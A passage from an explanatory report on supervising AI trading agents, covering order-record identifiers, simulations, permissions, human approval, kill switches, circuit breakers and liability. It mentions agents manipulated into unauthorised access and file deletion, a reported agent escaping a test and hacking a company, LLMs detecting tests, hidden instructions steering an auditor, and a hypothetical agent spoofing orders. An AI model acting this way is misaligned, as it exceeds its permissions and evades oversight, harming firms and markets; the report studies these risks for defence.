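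Because people can't read every decision, Ren and colleagues propose an AI agent to help with the review. Ordinary software would keep the records, rerun decisions and compare the trading agent's book with the broker's. An LLM would read the results, pick out cases that need attention and draft findings, citing a record for every statement. It could not change records and would come from a different model family than the agent under review, to reduce the chance of shared blind spots. A person would check and approve the findings.

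Much of the benefit would come from the ordinary software. In the NVIDIA case, a program that compared headlines with their source and holdings with the broker's statement would have found both errors without an LLM. The LLM would be more useful where the records are incomplete, such as when judging whether an order relied on a belief when nobody logged the connection. It could also sort through thousands of small discrepancies to find the few that matter.

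The design is only a proposal, and some of the evidence in the survey counts against it. In ReguSim, the test that compared agents' words with their orders, LLM monitors relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Removing the names lowered their detection score by 8 to 18 points, and a simple program trained on labelled examples did better than the LLMs. The human check may be weak too, because people who see many plausible drafts tend to stop opening the records behind them. An attacker could also target the auditor, which has to read the same planted text that misled the trading agent. Preventing the auditor from changing records limits the damage, but hidden instructions might still cause it to omit something from its findings.

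Ren and colleagues suggest planting known faults in a simulated trading history and counting how many of the affected decisions the auditor finds. They would also run the ordinary software alone on the same history. If the LLM found no additional affected decisions, a firm could leave it out and avoid supervising a second agent.

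## Watching many agents across a market

One firm's records, however complete, can't show whether agents at other firms sold for the same reason. A broker sees only its own customers' orders, and an exchange sees only the orders that reach it. A supervisor that collects records from all of them can add up the orders, which makes correlated behaviour much easier to detect.

In the earlier example, 1,000 agents each buy or sell one lot, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' choices. If they trade in rounds through 100 brokers, with ten agents at each, the typical imbalance between buying and selling at a single broker is 4.4 lots, compared with 3.2 if the agents traded independently. The broker would need a few dozen rounds to notice the difference. Across the whole market, the typical imbalance is 318 lots instead of 32, so a supervisor would usually notice within one or two rounds.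 But the supervisor has to know which accounts belong to agents, and today's records often don't show that.

### What order records identify

In the EU, investment firms report the trades they execute to their national regulator. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), each report identifies the client and any algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision or determined how to carry out the order. The firm chooses the algorithm's identifier, but it must use a different one for each set of code or trading strategy and apply it consistently. A regulator can therefore follow one firm's algorithm across every share and exchange.

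The regulator can't follow a model from one firm to another in this way. Two banks whose agents run on the same model report two unrelated codes. ESMA (2020) confirmed that a firm using another company's execution algorithm reports its own code, not the supplier's. If the supplier is an investment firm and handles the order, it files a separate report with its own code, but an AI company that only supplies a model files nothing.

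The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, and the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026) retains the algorithm codes in a new UK regime that starts in April 2028. Trading venues will also have to keep order records that include the codes for at least five years. Those records matter because transaction reports cover only completed trades, and a manipulative trader may cancel most orders.

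The US has a more complete record of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). According to CAT LLC (2026), the company that runs it, the SEC concluded after the 2010 flash crash that existing records couldn't fully explain that day's events. A 2012 rule required exchanges to build a system covering customers and orders in listed securities across all markets. Regulators can use it to follow a customer's order from a broker to several exchanges, but they can't tell from the customer's identity which model the customer's agent uses.

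India identifies algorithms more directly. Under *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's securities regulator, SEBI, exchanges issue a tag for each algorithm that outside providers offer through brokers, and every order from the algorithm must carry that tag. The broker needs the exchange's approval for each algorithm and for any change to it. The full framework took effect in April 2026, according to SEBI (2025). If ten customers of one broker rent the same registered algorithm, the exchange should see the same tag on orders from all ten accounts.

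Customers who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they send orders faster than a set rate. The National Stock Exchange sets that rate at ten orders a second, and orders from slower customers carry a standard tag that shows only that they came from software (NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025)). A thousand such customers could each send one order in the same second and all stay well below that rate.

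### Ten customers who share a model

Suppose ten customers at ten brokers each connect their own agent, and all ten agents run on the same model. A false report about a company appears, and within a minute every agent sells the company's shares.

In the EU, each broker reports its customer as the client. The field for the algorithm that made the investment decision stays empty, because firms fill it in only when they trade for themselves or manage a client's money under a discretionary mandate. The broker must also identify any person who decides on the client's behalf, but this probably doesn't cover software that the client runs. If the client specified how to execute the order, the execution field contains the default value "NORE", according to guidelines reproduced in Better Regulation's *Block 5* (2016). Otherwise it may contain the code for the broker's own routing software rather than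 the agent's.

| Records | What they show about each sale | What connects the ten sales |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK transaction reports | The customer's name and date of birth, but no code for the agent | The share and the timing |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | The customer's identifier and the order's path through the market | The share and the timing |
| Indian exchange records | The customer's account and a standard tag | The share, the timing and the use of software |

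A supervisor could still notice ten sales within a minute, but people who had read the same false report might have sold then too. The right response depends on the cause. If a model is misreading the news, its developer may be able to correct it. The supervisor would then also need to know how many other accounts use that model and haven't sold yet, but none of these records contains that number.

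### Identifiers for agents and models

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and various colleagues have proposed identifiers that could help close this gap. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes an identifier that links an action to the agent, its user, and the companies that developed and deployed it. An attached "agent card" could hold further details. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an ID for each running instance, such as a single chat session, and lists financial transactions among the uses for which IDs seem most justified.

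If each instance had its own ID, the ten sales in the example would carry ten different IDs, so each order would also need to carry the name and version of the model. The IDs would have to work across brokers too. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. If each broker used local identifiers, a supervisor would face the same problem as with the EU's firm-assigned codes.

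The company deploying the agent could issue the ID, the broker could pass it on with the order, and the supervisor could store it with the other order records. The supervisor could then measure how much of the selling came from one model and how many of its users still held the shares.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that criminals could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. In a market, a trader who knew that a model tended to sell after a 3% fall could push the price down to trigger those sales. This is a good reason to show IDs only to supervisors, but Chan and colleagues note that spotting some of the risks from interacting agents may require the agents to see one another's IDs.

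Some agents would also escape the ID system. An agent that operates a broker's website through a browser looks much like the customer, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home could leave out the ID. Even accurate IDs would only partly show which agents are likely to act alike, because agents on the same model don't always behave the same way and agents on different models may react to the same headline.

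### Registers and surveys

An authority could keep a register of agents instead of labelling orders. The EU already has a database in which providers must register certain high-risk AI systems before selling them or putting them into service. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the database records that a system exists and who provides it, but doesn't link that record to the system's behaviour in use. The database also omits agents outside the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which doesn't include algorithmic trading. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed a broader, tiered register for AI agents, modelled on corporate law.

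India's exchanges come closer to keeping a register of trading agents. If users can't see an algorithm's logic, its provider must maintain a research report on it and register it again whenever the logic changes. This is workable for a program with a fixed strategy, but an LLM agent might choose a new strategy every morning, so its entry would either go out of date or need constant renewal. A list of agents also doesn't show how large each one is, since one entry might be an agent with $500 and the next an agent with a million users.

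Surveys can measure scale if they ask firms what they use each model for. A count of the firms using each model would be a poor measure of market risk, because one firm may use a model for emails and another may use it for trading. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey the firms they regulate about AI every two years. They also set up the AI Consortium, a group of experts from the public and private sectors whose work includes the risks of relying on a few model suppliers (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

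Suppose instead that a survey finds three models running 50%, 30% and 20% of trading agents, which are of similar size. Two agents chosen at random have a 38% chance of sharing a model (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If orders have a correlation of 0.5 between agents on the same model and 0.1 between agents on different models, the average correlation is about 0.25. For 1,000 agents, this raises the typical imbalance from 32 lots to about 500. A supervisor can calculate the 38% from the survey, but can learn the correlations only from orders or tests.

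Firms' answers could also be wrong, because a firm may not know which model is inside software it rents. AI companies know how much each customer uses their models, but not always whether the customer is using them to trade.

### Using AI to search the records

A supervisor could instead use AI to search existing order records for accounts that repeatedly trade in similar ways. This might reveal undeclared connections, including between agents operating through a browser. Breeden describes more modest uses at the Bank of England so far, such as forecasting bank distress. The Bank's supervisory arm is also exploring LLMs that extract data and answer questions in ordinary language.

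False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a program checks a million pairs of accounts, of which 100 use the same agent. If it finds 90% of those pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Many of the false alerts would involve people who follow the same newsletter or hold funds that track the same index. A stricter program would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the real connections. Users who knew about the search could vary the timing and size of their orders to avoid detection. A program built on the same model as the agents might also overlook the same things they do.

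### Testing agents in simulated markets

Order records only cover what has already happened, so central banks also want to test how agents would behave in a crisis. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that the Bank of England was working with international counterparts on simulations to examine when trading agents would make a crisis worse by herding or otherwise acting alike. The simulations could also test remedies, such as adding public policy aims to the agents' goals.

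As part of its testing programme, the Bank is also analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets. The results will inform its broader stress tests. It is also adding AI scenarios to tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and operational failures. The Financial Policy Committee has separately asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

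Project Logos is a simulation of this kind. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank through its innovation centres in London and the euro area. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the team is building a simulated market in which LLM agents act as portfolio managers. The team will observe how the agents interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time, and will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules.

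Comparing LLM fund managers with rule-based ones is useful because a market can fall sharply without any LLMs in it. A rule-based manager might always hold 60% of a fund in shares and 40% in bonds, so researchers can work out how it would respond to any price change. They could simulate the same shock first with 100 such managers, then with LLMs replacing 10, 50 or all of them. If the market fell further as more LLMs were added, the LLMs would be the likely cause of the extra fall.

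The project also aims to find what drives correlated behaviour, examine how agents amplify stress and test interventions. BIS plans a proof of concept and a report. It listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and no results had appeared by early December.

A more ambitious idea is a simulated copy of the financial system. Supervisors would load it with real institutions' holdings, debts and risk limits, and connect copies of the agents those institutions use. They could then introduce a shock, let the agents trade, recalculate prices and losses, and repeat. Researchers could also use the simulation for a forced-deviation audit, in which they make one agent compete harder and see whether its rivals punish it. However, firms would have to hand over very sensitive information, and the simulation would become outdated whenever they changed their positions or models.

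### How far a simulation carries over

A simulation can reveal a previously unconsidered way for agents to cause trouble. It is much less reliable for predicting how large the trouble would be, because the result depends heavily on how its designers make prices respond to orders. Suppose that in the real market each 1% fall triggers enough selling to push prices down a further 0.8%, so an initial fall of 2% eventually becomes 10%. If the simulated price impact is half the real one, each 1% fall causes a further fall of only 0.4%, and the same initial fall becomes about 3.3%.

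The agents may also behave differently in a test than in a real market. Goldstein argued that algorithms, unlike human volunteers, don't know they are in a laboratory. This is true of a Q-learning program, but an LLM might detect a test from an odd prompt or an implausible news story. Replaying a past crisis doesn't solve the problem, since the model's training data may include how the crisis ended.

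A better check would be for researchers to publish a forecast before an event such as a central bank's interest-rate announcement. They would use the simulation to predict how much agents on each model will buy or sell, then compare the prediction with real orders. Several accurate forecasts on ordinary days would give some confidence in the simulation, though not necessarily for a crisis unlike anything in the record. The comparison requires order records that identify agents and their models, so better identifiers would make simulations more useful.

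### Agents outside the reach of supervision

Financial supervisors mostly oversee financial firms, but individuals and ordinary companies now have agents too. The broker must report trades, not the customer or the company that built the customer's agent. India's SEBI says it does not regulate algorithm providers. It makes brokers responsible for handling customers' complaints about algorithmic trading and for monitoring the connections used for it. It also requires the providers to join a list approved by the exchanges. This gives SEBI some influence over companies it doesn't supervise, as long as their customers trade through an Indian broker.

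Agents that move cash between banks are harder to monitor. If 5,000 companies each told their agents to keep $2 million of spare cash at whichever bank pays the most interest, a small change in rates could move $10 billion in a morning. The bank losing the money would see ordinary transfers that its customers had authorised, and might not know that agents had made them. A central bank that runs the payment system would see the total flow between banks, but not that the companies had given their agents the same instruction.

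US law has long restricted the deposits that weaker banks may accept from deposit brokers, who place other people's money and tend to move it quickly. Bank regulators can enforce those limits on banks but have no general authority over the brokers. A general-purpose AI assistant may not count as a deposit broker, because the definition excludes agents whose primary purpose is not placing deposits.

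Anyone can read the transactions on a public cryptocurrency blockchain, but the record doesn't show who owns a wallet or what software controls it. The Bank of England tries to learn about activity outside its oversight by talking to market participants it doesn't regulate. Those conversations can reveal a new practice early, but they can't show how many households have adopted it.

### Privacy, confidentiality and cost

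A record of everyone's trades is already sensitive, and adding the name of each person's AI assistant would make it more sensitive. In April, the SEC (2026) asked for comments on possible changes to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) as part of a continuing review. Its reasons included civil liberties, privacy, confidentiality, cost and cybersecurity. The CAT no longer collects some customer details, and regulators now get them mainly through an older request system called Electronic Blue Sheets, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*.

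That separation would suit monitoring agents. A supervisor can discover that ten accounts use one model without knowing who owns the accounts, and request the names only if it finds a reason to investigate. The separation offers less protection to trading firms, whose orders could reveal a valuable strategy even without a name. SEBI has told India's exchanges to consider confidentiality agreements and encrypted submissions for the algorithms that individuals use.

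Cost may be the bigger obstacle, because regulators are trying to make reporting cheaper. UK firms spend £493 million a year on transaction reports, and the FCA (2026) expects its new rules to cut this to about £385 million. The FCA kept the algorithm codes despite that effort, which suggests it finds them useful. In March 2026, the SEC approved changes to the CAT that should save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with its 2025 budget. A new field for agents and models would add back some of the cost, because brokers would have to collect and check the information.

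There is also a dispute over who should run and pay for such a system. SIFMA, which represents US securities firms, blames the CAT's funding and governance for large cost overruns and wants the SEC to take direct control (SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* (2026)). In November the SEC proposed taking control and replacing industry funding with money from Congress (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)). Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as now. The proposal is open for public comment until 25 January 2027, so anyone who wants the records to identify AI agents can ask for that in a comment.

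## Limiting and stopping agents

A supervisor that sees many agents selling at once still needs a way to stop them, and a firm needs a way to stop its own agents. Six controls can apply to an agent's action before the trade or payment is complete.

| Control | What triggers it | What it stops | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions in the mandate | A request for a tool, account or asset the agent may not use | That action | Bad decisions within the permissions |
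| Spending limit | A payment above a set amount or to an unlisted payee | That payment | Wrong purchases below the limit |
| Human approval | An order that a rule sends to a person | The order, until the person decides | Orders the rule lets through, and errors the person misses |
| Pre-trade control | An extreme price or size, or too many orders | The order, or all further orders | Normal-looking orders with a bad reason behind them |
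| Kill switch | A person's decision or an automatic alarm | New orders and orders still waiting | Completed trades and the positions they created |
| Circuit breaker | A large price move | Everyone's trading in a share or a whole market | The reason for the selling, and markets outside the halt |

Binding rules on trading mostly concern pre-trade controls, kill switches and circuit breakers. Permissions and approval get more attention in voluntary guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published on 10 June, listed 12 practices for firms to choose from. The final version followed on 15 October and is still not a binding standard, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The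 trade association GFMA (2026) had asked the FSB to keep the guidance based on principles and not to let its case studies become prescriptive rules. That flexibility suits firms of different sizes, but under the consultation report each firm decides how large a payment must be before a person has to approve it.

### Permissions

Permissions work best when software outside the agent enforces them. In a test by Gong, Samawi and Medda, such software blocked every unauthorised action, while rules in the prompt did not.

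The FSB recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent, and any sub-agents it uses, only the access their tasks require. An agent that researches shares needs to read prices and company filings, but not to move cash. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems they weren't authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Such an attempt would fail if the agent's account had no right to delete anything, even if the agent had been manipulated.

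Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. In a response to the consultation, Ramasamy warned that a chain of low-risk AI components can produce a high-risk action. If one agent is allowed to edit a firm's list of approved suppliers and another is allowed to pay anyone on the list, together they can pay anybody. A firm therefore has to review what its agents can do together, which gets harder with every agent it adds.

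### Spending limits and consent

A limit on each payment does little without a limit on the total. If an agent is allowed to spend up to $50 at a time and gets stuck in a loop that makes a payment every ten seconds, it can spend $18,000 in an hour. A daily limit of $200 would stop it after four $50 payments. For larger sums, the FSB suggests requiring approval from one or two people, or keeping agents out of the payment system so that a person makes each payment.

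Consent is harder to define than a spending limit. Breeden asked in June how customers can securely authorise an agent to make several transactions. A customer who tells an agent to book a holiday for up to $2,000 might expect to pay for a flight and a hotel. If the agent also buys $150 of travel insurance, it is still within the limit but may have gone beyond what the customer agreed to. The customer could list the permitted kinds of purchase, or approve the whole basket before the agent pays for anything.

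Limits matter more on a blockchain, where nobody can reverse a mistaken payment. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that whoever holds a wallet's signing key, the secret code that authorises its transactions, controls the money in it. An agent with the only key to a wallet can therefore empty it. Newer programmable wallets don't tie the authority to approve transactions to a single key. The owner could let the agent's key spend up to $100 a day at listed addresses, and keep another key that can cancel this permission.

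A spending limit also doesn't control the price the agent pays. On many blockchains, other traders can see a transaction before it is final and buy first, which raises the agent's price. The agent might spend its full $100 limit and receive tokens worth $90. The wallet should therefore enforce a worst acceptable price, much like a limit order on an exchange.

### How many orders a person can approve

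A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each order can check 120 an hour. If an agent proposes 400 an hour, the firm must either employ four reviewers or choose which orders to check. If a proper check takes two minutes, the firm needs 14 reviewers to check every order.

Averages also hide the busiest periods. Suppose the agent proposes all 400 orders within five minutes because prices are falling. Four reviewers clear 40 of them in that time and need another 45 minutes for the rest. By then many of the orders are based on outdated prices, and reviewers who know this will be tempted to hurry.

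The simplest way to choose which orders to review is by size. If 20 of the 400 orders exceed $50,000, one reviewer can check those in ten minutes. But large traders normally split their orders, so an agent buying $200,000 of one stock may send five orders of $40,000, all below the threshold. The rule works better if it applies to the total the agent buys or sells in the same stock over a day.

Random samples catch repeated faults more reliably than single ones. If one reviewer checks 120 of the 400 orders at random, they will miss a single disastrous order 70% of the time, but if a fault affects ten orders, they will miss all ten less than 3% of the time. Finding one of the ten tells the firm that something is wrong, though most of the faulty orders may already have reached the market.

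Under approval by exception, the agent acts freely within set boundaries and requests approval before crossing them. Ramasamy calls these boundaries an "action authority envelope" and wants software to enforce them. The FSB gives a low confidence score as one example of when a person might step in, but LLMs are often overconfident, so an agent relying on this trigger may not request review when it is most needed. Safer triggers are facts that other software can check, such as a share the agent has never traded, a price far from the last trade, or a position that would exceed a tenth of the fund.

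One reviewer can apply all three rules. In an hour, the reviewer might check the 20 largest orders, 30 exceptions and a random sample of 70 others. These add up to 120 orders, the most one reviewer can check in an hour, so the firm would still need a second person for busy periods.

The FSB moved further towards this kind of selection in its final guidance. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval and to supervise higher-risk uses more closely. It also dropped its June suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans". This change matters for approval because a manager can reasonably trust an employee with larger orders after a year of good small ones, but an agent with the same record may fail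 the first time it meets an unusual situation.

Human reviewers can also fail to check properly. The FSB advises firms to watch for reviewers who approve everything unchanged, to reward careful decisions, and to assign monitoring to staff who did not design the system. But a reviewer who approves 99% of orders may be careless or may be supervising a good agent. A firm could find out which by occasionally adding a plainly bad order to the queue, blocked from reaching the market even if the reviewer approves it.

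Even a careful reviewer sees only one firm's orders, so a hundred reviewers might each approve a sensible sale without knowing that the other 99 are doing the same. Breeden thinks it unlikely that people could approve every action an agent takes, and says that more sophisticated governance may be necessary. Fast trading does produce too many orders for people to approve each one, but they could do so for a pension fund that places five orders a week.

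### Pre-trade controls

Automatic checks can examine every order in a fraction of a second. RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for firms that use algorithmic trading, requires:

- price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range
- a maximum value and a maximum volume for each order
- a limit on how many messages the firm sends to place, change or cancel orders
- a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat before the system switches off and waits for a designated member of staff to restart it

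The firm chooses the numerical limits. It must also set limits on its overall risk and monitor its trading with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. Staff can override a blocked order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that have access to an exchange or give it to customers. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, that break price or size limits, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks. It must review its system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that it complies. Orders from a retail customer's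 agent are therefore subject to these checks, even though the rule applies to neither the customer nor the AI company.

Pre-trade controls catch an order priced at $400 instead of $40, but not a correctly priced order for 100 shares that an agent places because of a false headline. The limit on repeated strategies is also hard to apply to LLM agents. An agent that writes a new plan each time could buy the same stock 50 times for 50 differently worded reasons, and the firm would have to decide whether those purchases count as one strategy. Counting the trades in each stock would make that decision unnecessary.

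An agent also needs a limit on its total position, because only that would stop it from building up a large position through many permitted orders. If it may send one order a second, each worth up to $100,000, it can commit $6 million in a minute without breaking the limit on order size or rate.

### Knight Capital's missing limit

The lack of such a limit hurt Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of Knight's eight order-routing servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it back on. The function broke customers' orders into smaller ones, but a later change to the software had disconnected the part that detected when an order was complete, so the function kept sending more orders.

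Over about 45 minutes, the malfunction turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

One account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders, and the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly.

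The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the market access rule, which was already in force. Knight's program had no AI and made no decisions of its own. A modern agent could produce the same flood of orders for a less obvious reason, but a limit on total positions would stop the orders even if no one understood the cause.

### The kill switch

RTS 6 requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, at every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one agent without stopping the rest. The US market access rule doesn't mention a kill switch by name.

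An agent's trading can continue after its model is turned off. The agent may have left limit orders in the book, scheduled purchases for the next day, or handed a large sale to a broker's algorithm that will execute it over several hours. A kill switch therefore has to block the agent's access to the market and cancel its outstanding orders and instructions. Similarly, when a customer disconnects an AI assistant from a brokerage account, orders the assistant has already placed may stay open.

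The switch also has to be one the agent can't tamper with. Reuters links policymakers' growing concern to incidents such as one in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A trading firm could put the switch on a separate system, run by staff whose passwords the agent can't use, and test the switch regularly while the agent has live orders.

The FSB describes switches that range from shutting an agent down completely to gradually handing its work over to people. A firm might first stop a trading agent from opening new positions, then require approval for it to close existing ones, and finally cut off its access to the market. A gradual handover gives people time to take over, but Knight's losses show why a firm also needs a switch that works within seconds.

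### Circuit breakers

Price moves trigger a circuit breaker, regardless of who caused them. In the United States, the market-wide thresholds are based on the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All share trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
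| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Individual US shares also have price bands. For most large companies, shares can't normally trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, and the band widens near the close. If the best buying or selling price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a significant price move, but each exchange sets its own thresholds.

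Slower falls don't trigger these rules. An index can lose 3% a day for three days, almost 9% in total, without a market-wide halt. The US share-market halts also don't stop agents from trading cryptocurrencies, which trade around the clock. A pause helps only if traders use it. Fifteen minutes is long enough for an agent to check a headline against its original source, but if the headline is false, an agent that only waits will resume selling because of it.

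Breeden raised the possibility of further guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In the speech, this was a question for the simulations that the Bank of England is working on with other central banks. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes it sound close to a plan.

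A guardrail would do less damage if it stopped only the agents running on a faulty model. Suppose 600 agents are each selling one lot, 400 are each buying one, and 300 of the sellers run on a faulty model. Stopping only those 300 leaves 300 sellers and 400 buyers, which removes the net selling pressure on the price. Stopping all 1,000 agents would remove the buyers too. But to stop only the faulty agents, an exchange would have to know which model each agent uses, and today's order records don't include that.

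Breeden also suggested examining whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. In the earlier market-stress example, an action earned the agent 0.05 on average and cost other investors 5. If the agent counted more than 1% of those losses as its own, the action would no longer be worthwhile. In practice, the agent would have to estimate how much it had contributed to a crisis. A firm that adopted such an objective alone would give up profits that its competitors could keep, so the idea probably needs a rule that applies to all firms.

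### What stopping costs

Stopping an agent does not close the positions it has already opened. For example, an agent might buy $5 million of shares and be about to sell $5 million of index futures to protect against a fall. If a kill switch stops the agent between the two trades and the market drops 2%, the fund loses about $100,000, most of which the futures would have covered. Cancelling every open order can also remove orders meant to limit losses. The people who take over also need time to understand the agent's positions, and reviewing 200 of them at 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes.

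When firms switch off trading agents, other traders lose liquidity. Suppose five market makers each offer to buy the same number of shares at the best price, and two of them switch off agents that run on the same faulty model. The number of shares that traders can sell at that price falls by 40%. The next large sale moves the price further, which may trigger loss limits or kill switches at other firms. During a market-wide halt, nobody can sell, including an investor who needs cash that day for unrelated reasons.

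Traders may also rush to sell before a halt stops trading. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% move in a leading share index and closure for the day after 7%. Three days later, prices fell 5% soon after the market opened, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of the pause ending. The authorities suspended the system that evening. The narrow gap between the two thresholds gave sellers an obvious reason to hurry, though worries about China's currency were also pushing prices down.

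The US thresholds leave more room. A 7% fall halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the fall didn't reach 13% on any of those days. But agents might be better than people at calculating how close a halt is, and faster to act on it. A firm's own kill switch should cause less of a rush, because other traders don't know what sets it off. But if the agent's prompt includes the rule that a 5% loss will shut it down, the agent has a reason to sell everything at 4.8%.

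## Who is responsible, and what new rules are proposed

Stopping an agent limits the damage, but somebody still has to pay for the losses it has caused. The agent can't pay, because it has no legal status and owns nothing. In finance, responsibility usually falls first on the regulated firm that sent the order. This works well when the offence is poor control of software, but less well when the offence depends on what somebody intended or agreed, or when the agent belongs to someone outside the financial industry.

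### What firms already answer for

An EU investment firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the trading rules even when it uses someone else's algorithm, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS's summary of ESMA's 2026 briefing.

Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange through the broker's own connection. If the client is not an investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for complying with the rules on algorithmic trading. So if a manufacturer's agent invests spare cash this way, the broker is responsible for compliance. Responsibility is less clear when one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it. ESMA seems to hold the executing firm responsible, but CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice.

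In the US, FINRA intends its rules to be technology neutral, so they still apply when brokers use generative AI, as Ruppert points out. Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep it within the law, and a broker can break this rule without anyone intending harm.

In the UK, senior managers can also be held personally responsible. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The FCA can penalise senior managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A manager who tested an agent thoroughly might meet that standard even if the agent later did something no test had revealed, but the firm would still be responsible for the breach.

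### Offences that depend on intent

In 2015 a US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. Coscia used a program to place the orders, and its programmer testified that Coscia had wanted it to act "like a decoy", which was strong evidence of intent. An LLM agent might place the same orders after being told only to get a good price.

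Courts can also consider what a program's author knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court dealt with automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court examined what the person who wrote the seller's program knew, and it upheld the trades. The program always did the same thing in the same situation, so its author's choices explained its behaviour, but an agent that writes its own plan has no comparable author.

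Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. Orders can count as manipulation if they are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, although a trader can argue that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Intent matters more for criminal penalties, which EU law requires for serious cases of intentional manipulation.

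### A case in which nobody ordered the manipulation

Suppose an investment firm tells its agent to sell 50,000 shares at the best price it can get. The highest bid is $20.00. The agent offers 5,000 shares at $20.03 and, at the same moment, places orders to buy 30,000 shares just below $20.00. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids, and one of them buys the 5,000 shares. The agent then cancels its buy orders. It does this ten times and sells all the shares for $1,500 more than they would have fetched at $20.00.

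| Who might be liable | For what | Test | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Manipulation under EU rules | Whether the orders were likely to mislead | Order-book records |
| The firm | Poor systems and controls | Whether its testing and monitoring met the rules | Test results, alerts and the response to them |
| The firm or a trader | Securities fraud in the US | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness | Instructions, messages and what staff knew |
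| A senior manager in the UK | Failing to prevent the firm's breach | Whether the manager took reasonable steps | Approvals, reviews and earlier warnings |
| The model's supplier | Breach of contract or negligence | What it promised and how careful it was | The contract and any known defects |

The EU manipulation case looks the easiest to prove. The firm wanted only to sell, so it had no obvious reason to place buy orders totaling 300,000 shares. The firm's instruction therefore helps show that the orders were misleading, even though it also helps the firm deny any intent.

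A US fraud case would need a person with the relevant state of mind. The agent's log might include a line such as "place bids to support the price", but no employee wrote it, and an agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its actions. The case becomes much stronger if a compliance officer saw an alert after the first sale and let the agent continue, because somebody at the firm then knew what was happening.

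A test based on intent gives firms a reason not to look closely at what their agents do. Monitoring duties counter that incentive. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to run automated surveillance for manipulation, and a firm that ignores the alerts can be in breach even if nobody can prove fraud.

If the agent belongs to an individual with a brokerage account, the EU test could make that person liable for orders they neither saw nor understood. A regulator might reasonably decide not to fine them, but the AI company placed no order and the broker's main duty is to detect and report suspicious ones, so other traders' losses might go uncompensated.

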